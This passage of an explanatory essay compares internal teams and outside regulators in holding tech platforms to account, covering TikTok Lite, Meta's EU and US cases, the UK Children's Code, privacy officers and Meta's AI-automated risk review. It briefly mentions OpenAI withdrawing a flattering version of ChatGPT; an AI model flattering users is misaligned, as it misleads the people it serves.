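One case the European Commission has closed concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. TikTok had not given the Commission a risk assessment before the launch. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings, saying it was concerned about addictive effects, especially on children, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August.

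The case took 105 days and needed no leaked documents, because anyone could see how the rewards worked and the law already required an assessment. But the programme was an unusually easy target. It was only weeks old and ran in two countries, so TikTok gave up much less than it would have by changing its main feed. The Commission also accepted the promise without ruling that TikTok had broken the law.

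The Commission's case against Meta is much more ambitious. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram breach the act through addictive design, naming endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. It had issued separate preliminary findings in April about children under 13. PPC Land points out that Meta's US settlement now addresses three of those four features for teenagers, but only in the states it covers. Preliminary findings are accusations that Meta can answer, and they do not require it to change anything.

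The United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, sets 15 standards under data-protection law for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Services should set children's privacy settings to high by default and should not use design tricks to get children to weaken them. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, brought the code into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply.

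Several companies changed their products just before that year ended. In July 2021, Instagram introduced private accounts for new teenage users. In August, TikTok stopped sending notifications to teenagers late in the evening, and Google turned off autoplay by default for YouTube users under 18. The companies generally presented these changes as their own initiatives, but the timing fits a response to the code, not to Haugen's documents, which became public only in September.

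*Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (Steve Wood, 2024) counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021. This is evidence that companies act when a rule is about to bind them, although other upcoming laws and growing public criticism may also have contributed.

The count is a limited measure of success because it gives a new entry in a settings menu the same weight as a new default for millions of children. It also relies on company announcements, so it doesn't establish whether children were better off. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigned for the code, helps run the research centre that published his study.

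Private accounts are probably the clearest example of what the code may have added. Meta introduced them for many new users five weeks before the code's deadline, eleven months after rejecting the proposal on its growth team's advice. The version it chose put less growth at risk, which may also explain why managers accepted it.

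## How internal and external accountability compare

Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram required both an internal proposal and an outside deadline. Instagram's researchers knew what teenagers needed but couldn't make Meta provide it. The British regulator knew much less about how teenagers used the app, but it could penalise Meta for weak default settings. Internal teams and outside authorities generally differ in this way, though there are exceptions on both sides.

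### Knowledge and speed

Employees know far more about a product than outsiders do. Meta's staff could test hiding like counts on Instagram users, which none of the courts or regulators discussed here has done. The states based many of their demands in the 2026 settlement on what Meta's staff had found. But a company can choose not to find out, as Meta did when it stopped Project Mercury.

An internal team can also act much sooner, though it often doesn't. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas Meta delayed private accounts for years. Lawsuits are more consistently slow. Seven years passed between the Daisy test and the court order to hide like counts. Regulators can move faster if they don't have to prove harm first, as in the European Commission's case against TikTok's rewards programme.

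### Power to compel and independence from growth

Most internal teams can only advise, whereas courts can impose penalties that executives cannot overrule. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026). The award is five times the penalty the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, imposed on Facebook in 2019.

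Companies sometimes disobey even legal orders. Facebook paid the 2019 penalty for violating an earlier privacy settlement with the same agency, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. A company that expects regulators to take years to prove a violation may think it cheaper to break the order than to change the product.

Internal staff are also less independent, even when they are investigating past mistakes. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook investigated other developers whose apps had used its data. A former employee told New Mexico jurors that executives had weakened the investigation through their anger over its cost and their pressure to finish it, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. That is one witness's account, but it describes pressure those executives couldn't have put on a state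 investigator.

Outside authorities have interests of their own. The states will receive more money if Meta's rivals accept similar terms, and an authority concerned with one harm may tolerate another. *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement* (Greene, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the deal will reduce users' anonymity and expose them to more data breaches and government requests for their data. The states accepted some loss of privacy for everyone to protect teenagers. That may be the right choice, but the states' independence from growth targets doesn't guarantee that it is.

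### The competition problem

An internal team can change only its own company's products, which matters if users can easily switch to a rival. Suppose two video apps, A and B, are each considering a daily time limit. If both adopt it, each loses $2 million a year because people watch less. If only A adopts it, A loses $10 million because many of its users move to B, which gains $6 million. Suppose each company's managers think reducing their own app's harm is worth $5 million, whether because they expect fewer lawsuits or because they care about their users.

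The table adds these invented figures together, in millions of dollars a year:

| | B limits use | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits use | A +3, B +3 | A −5, B +6 |
| A does not | A +6, B −5 | A 0, B 0 |

If B limits use, A gets 6 by not limiting it and 3 by limiting it. If B doesn't limit use, A gets 0 by not limiting it either and loses 5 by limiting it alone. So A does better without a limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither adopts one, although both would be better off if both did. A's well-being team could persuade every manager at A that the limit was worth $5 million and still fail to get it adopted. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem because neither can then gain by refusing.

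If the managers don't value reducing harm, a common rule simply costs each company $2 million, and both will probably oppose it. The case for the rule then depends entirely on its effect on users.

The problem also disappears if the safer app keeps most of its users. If acting alone cost A only $3 million and brought B $1 million, A would still gain $2 million. If B already had a limit, A would get $3 million by matching it and $1 million by not matching it. A should therefore adopt the limit whatever B does, so an internal team could win the argument without legal backing.

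Some real changes seem to fit this second case. Facebook's users stayed as active after it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and teenagers in the Daisy test didn't spend measurably less time on Instagram. People also hesitate to leave a network their friends use. Managers who cite competition should therefore have some evidence that users would switch. Meta forecast that private accounts would reduce the number of teenagers using Instagram each day, but a teenager who uses Instagram less hasn't necessarily gone to TikTok.

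Legislation can cover a whole industry, whereas a judgment normally binds only the companies in the case. Some terms of the 2026 settlement therefore depend on what rivals do. Two months after the deal, nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for laws to protect minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. AI developers face the same difficulty, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both included competitors' behaviour in the conditions of their release frameworks.

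### Durability, openness and lawful harm

Legal orders usually last longer than internal teams. The FTC's 2019 order provides for outside assessments of Facebook for 20 years, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. A company can still try to weaken an order in court. In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the Facebook order, partly to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer has since told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement. Some internal changes have lasted without legal protection, such as Facebook's reduced weighting for reshares of civic posts, but any later manager could reverse them.

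The public learns more from trials than from internal teams, but a regulator's routine supervision can be almost as secretive as a company's own reviews. The law professor Ari Waldman had to work from a redacted copy of an outside assessment that the FTC required of Google, and the auditor in the 2026 settlement will publish only summaries.

Internal teams have their clearest advantage when a harmful product is legal, since they can object without showing that it breaks a law. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information identifying the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Some years later the company fought US intelligence demands for customer data in a secret court. The law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan told their colleague Daniel Solove that the law on the books hadn't changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. Outside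 pressure also helped, because the first case had led to lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing.

A court has to find a violation before it can hold a company accountable. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly avoids this problem because it requires platforms to assess and reduce risks even when the content or feature causing them is legal. To enforce that requirement well, a regulator needs someone inside the company who understands the product.

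### What happens when the law requires an internal team

Companies have the longest experience of this combination in privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, compared how companies in the United States, Germany, France and Spain organised their privacy work. In the leading American and German companies, privacy officers were senior, had access to the board and could influence products during their design. One American officer had 20 full-time staff and directed 300 more people inside the business units. French and Spanish officers generally had less influence and spent more time on formalities such as registering databases.

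Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of this difference to the regulators. The FTC enforced a broad ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices and used cases, workshops and guidance to keep developing what the ban meant for privacy. American executives couldn't find a complete answer in the law, so they needed a privacy officer to judge what regulators and customers would expect next and whether a new product was acceptable. In France and Spain, detailed rules left officers less to interpret. A Spanish company, for example, could ask a lawyer which form to file.

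Germany shows that creating the post of privacy officer isn't enough. German law had required privacy officers for decades and had given them job security and access to the board, yet much of the system was still bureaucratic as late as 1999. Bamberger and Mulligan think more recent events gave the old requirements new force. Their interviewees said that data breaches and fines had helped turn works councils, which represent employees, into an important voice on privacy.

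These findings may be too favourable. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the original American study by Bamberger and Mulligan, drew on interviews with privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. Such people are likely to run better programmes than average and to think well of them.

In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman studied the engineers who were supposed to put the officers' policies into practice. Many made privacy decisions as they went along and prioritised speed. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that training, audits and paper trails had begun to replace the protection they were supposed to provide.

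Waldman later gave Solove an example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to assess the privacy risks of some projects in advance. At two companies, Waldman found that this assessment had become a small chart on engineers' desks, and one company told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The privacy staff he met discussed the assessments mainly as a way to spot legal risks to the company, though they were meant to spot risks to users.

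A lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) called it "a false conclusion" that assessments don't work. Waldman observed only some companies, so his evidence can't show how common bad assessments are. He may have described the same kind of company as Bamberger and Mulligan, but at a different level of the hierarchy. A chief privacy officer can have real influence over strategy while an engineer three levels below completes assessments as a formality.

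### How companies come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this paperwork can satisfy the law. She studied employment discrimination, where US law banned unequal treatment without saying exactly what employers had to do. Lawyers and personnel managers filled the gap, usually to avoid lawsuits. They wrote policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints procedures, and other companies copied them. Judges began to mention these arrangements as signs of fairness, and eventually some accepted them without checking whether they worked. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law governs end up shaping what it requires. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examines how the process influenced judges in discrimination cases.

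Suppose a new law required "appropriate" checks for bias in hiring software. Dana's company might produce a two-page form, and a consultant might sell the same form to fifty competitors. If a rejected applicant sued, the company could show that it had followed industry practice. The judge might accept the form as proof of an appropriate check, although nobody had tested whether the software ranked women lower.

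Edelman seems to disagree with Bamberger and Mulligan about vague laws. Edelman thinks vagueness lets employers define their own duties, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan credit it with making privacy officers influential. Both can be right, because the effect depends on who decides what the law means. The FTC and privacy campaigners kept raising expectations of how American companies should handle privacy, while employers had much more control over what counted as a fair workplace. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that such arrangements can overcome a company's financial interests without strong outside groups or a real risk of litigation. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves the question of when formal structures might work to further research.

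Even an active regulator can accept symbolic compliance. Waldman found that the assessment the FTC required of Google relied heavily on Google's own statements. The assessor concluded that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence.

### Three legal designs

Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways to give internal officers more independence. The GDPR requires some organizations to have a data protection officer, including companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The DSA requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function separate from their operations. The FTC's 2019 order applied only to Facebook.

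| | GDPR officer | DSA compliance function | 2019 FTC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personal data | Duties under the DSA, including reducing risks to minors | Privacy |
| Line to the top | Reports directly to the highest level of management | Head reports directly to the management body | A board committee of independent directors oversees the programme |
| Protection | The company can't dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job | The management body must approve removal of the head | Only the board committee can remove compliance officers |
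| Outside check | Regulators can demand information | Yearly independent audit; regulators can demand information | Outside assessor; the FTC can demand evidence |

Under the GDPR, a company must consult its data protection officer early and can't tell her what conclusions to reach. But her role is only to advise and monitor, so managers can launch a product over her objection. Her role is also limited to personal data, so she could question how Instagram uses a teenager's viewing history more easily than whether it should show like counts.

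The DSA covers more of the harms that integrity teams work on. A platform's compliance officers must make sure that it identifies its major risks and takes reasonable steps against them, and the head of compliance can warn the management body directly, but the law can't ensure that the management body listens. Meta has had to maintain a compliance function since 2023, yet in July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design.

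The 2019 order went further. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document the review, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog (2019). Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and the FTC warned that a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. The order also dealt with the weakness Waldman found at Google. It barred the assessor from basing its conclusions on management's assertions and kept managers out of the assessor's meetings with the board's privacy committee, according to JD Supra. It also let the FTC demand evidence using the same tools as a party to a lawsuit, Security Magazine reported.

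When the order took effect, Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) said the order had changed how the company built products. Two FTC commissioners had voted against the order. According to Hunton, one of them, Rohit Chopra, complained that it gave Facebook's officers and directors immunity for failing to ensure that the company obeyed the earlier settlement.

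### Meta's automated risk review

For some years, Meta's engineers couldn't send an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal* (2025). This gave the assessors unusual power, far more than Meta's Responsible Innovation team ever had.

Meta gave much of its risk review to the product teams in 2025. NPR obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually give an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. eMarketer relayed an earlier report by The Information that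 privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and integrity. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products.

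In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk staff. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, wrote that automation had made its compliance results more accurate and reliable, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Radical Compliance finds this plausible, because Meta had grown very fast and may have had many manual checks it could sensibly replace. Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) says the system finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and catches possible problems during development.

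AI may well do some of this review work better than people. It can check every project against the same rules, and human reviewers had made serious mistakes. For example, several Meta departments approved the rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. However, the system depends partly on answers from a team that wants to launch. An engineer who has learned to tick "no" can mislead an AI reviewer as easily as a human one, and perhaps more easily if the human would have asked a follow-up question. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that a reviewer also needs to understand who will use a product and in what circumstances.

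Meta says it audits the automated decisions. That should catch common errors but may miss rare ones. Suppose the system approves 9,000 changes a year and 20 of them have a serious problem. If staff recheck a random 5%, they will on average look at one of those 20. They would do better to recheck the riskiest changes, if they can tell which those are.

Nothing in the public record shows that automation breaks the 2019 order. The Hunton Privacy Blog describes the order as requiring Facebook to conduct and document a review, which software can do. Edelman's theory would predict something like this, because the company still conducts the required review but decides what it involves. The effect on users' safety is unknown because Meta hasn't published a comparison of the problems that people and the automated system each found.

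Stronger law seems to have made some difference. NPR reported that decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. But Radical Compliance reported that the October reorganisation also merged the data protection officer's office with other compliance teams. The GDPR protects the officer from dismissal for doing her job but doesn't give her staff the same protection.

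### What gives an internal team real force

A legal duty probably helps most, because staff at a launch review can then tell a manager that the company must assess a risk before launch, instead of asking for a favour that will lose the company users. The duty has to cover the harm in question and be specific enough that a company can't satisfy it by filling in a form. California's SB 53 does some of this for AI developers by making them follow the safety frameworks they publish, though the developers write those frameworks themselves.

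An officer with direct access to the board can bypass the executive whose launch she wants to delay. This access helps less at Meta than at most companies because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. His control is a good reason to have independent directors oversee the programme and an outside assessor report to them.

Protection from dismissal helps an officer who is willing to object, but it can't make an unwilling one do so. Protti moved into his privacy role as part of the 2019 settlement, and he announced the job cuts. The protection would help more if it also covered the officer's staff and budget, since an officer without reviewers has to rely on what product teams report.

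Records that a regulator can demand make the other protections easier to enforce. A regulator with the right to see Meta's launch decisions could have learned in 2020 that only the growth team opposed private accounts. But people who expect a regulator to read their records may write less down or let lawyers rewrite them. A law could reduce that problem by requiring managers to record their reasons whenever they overrule a safety recommendation.
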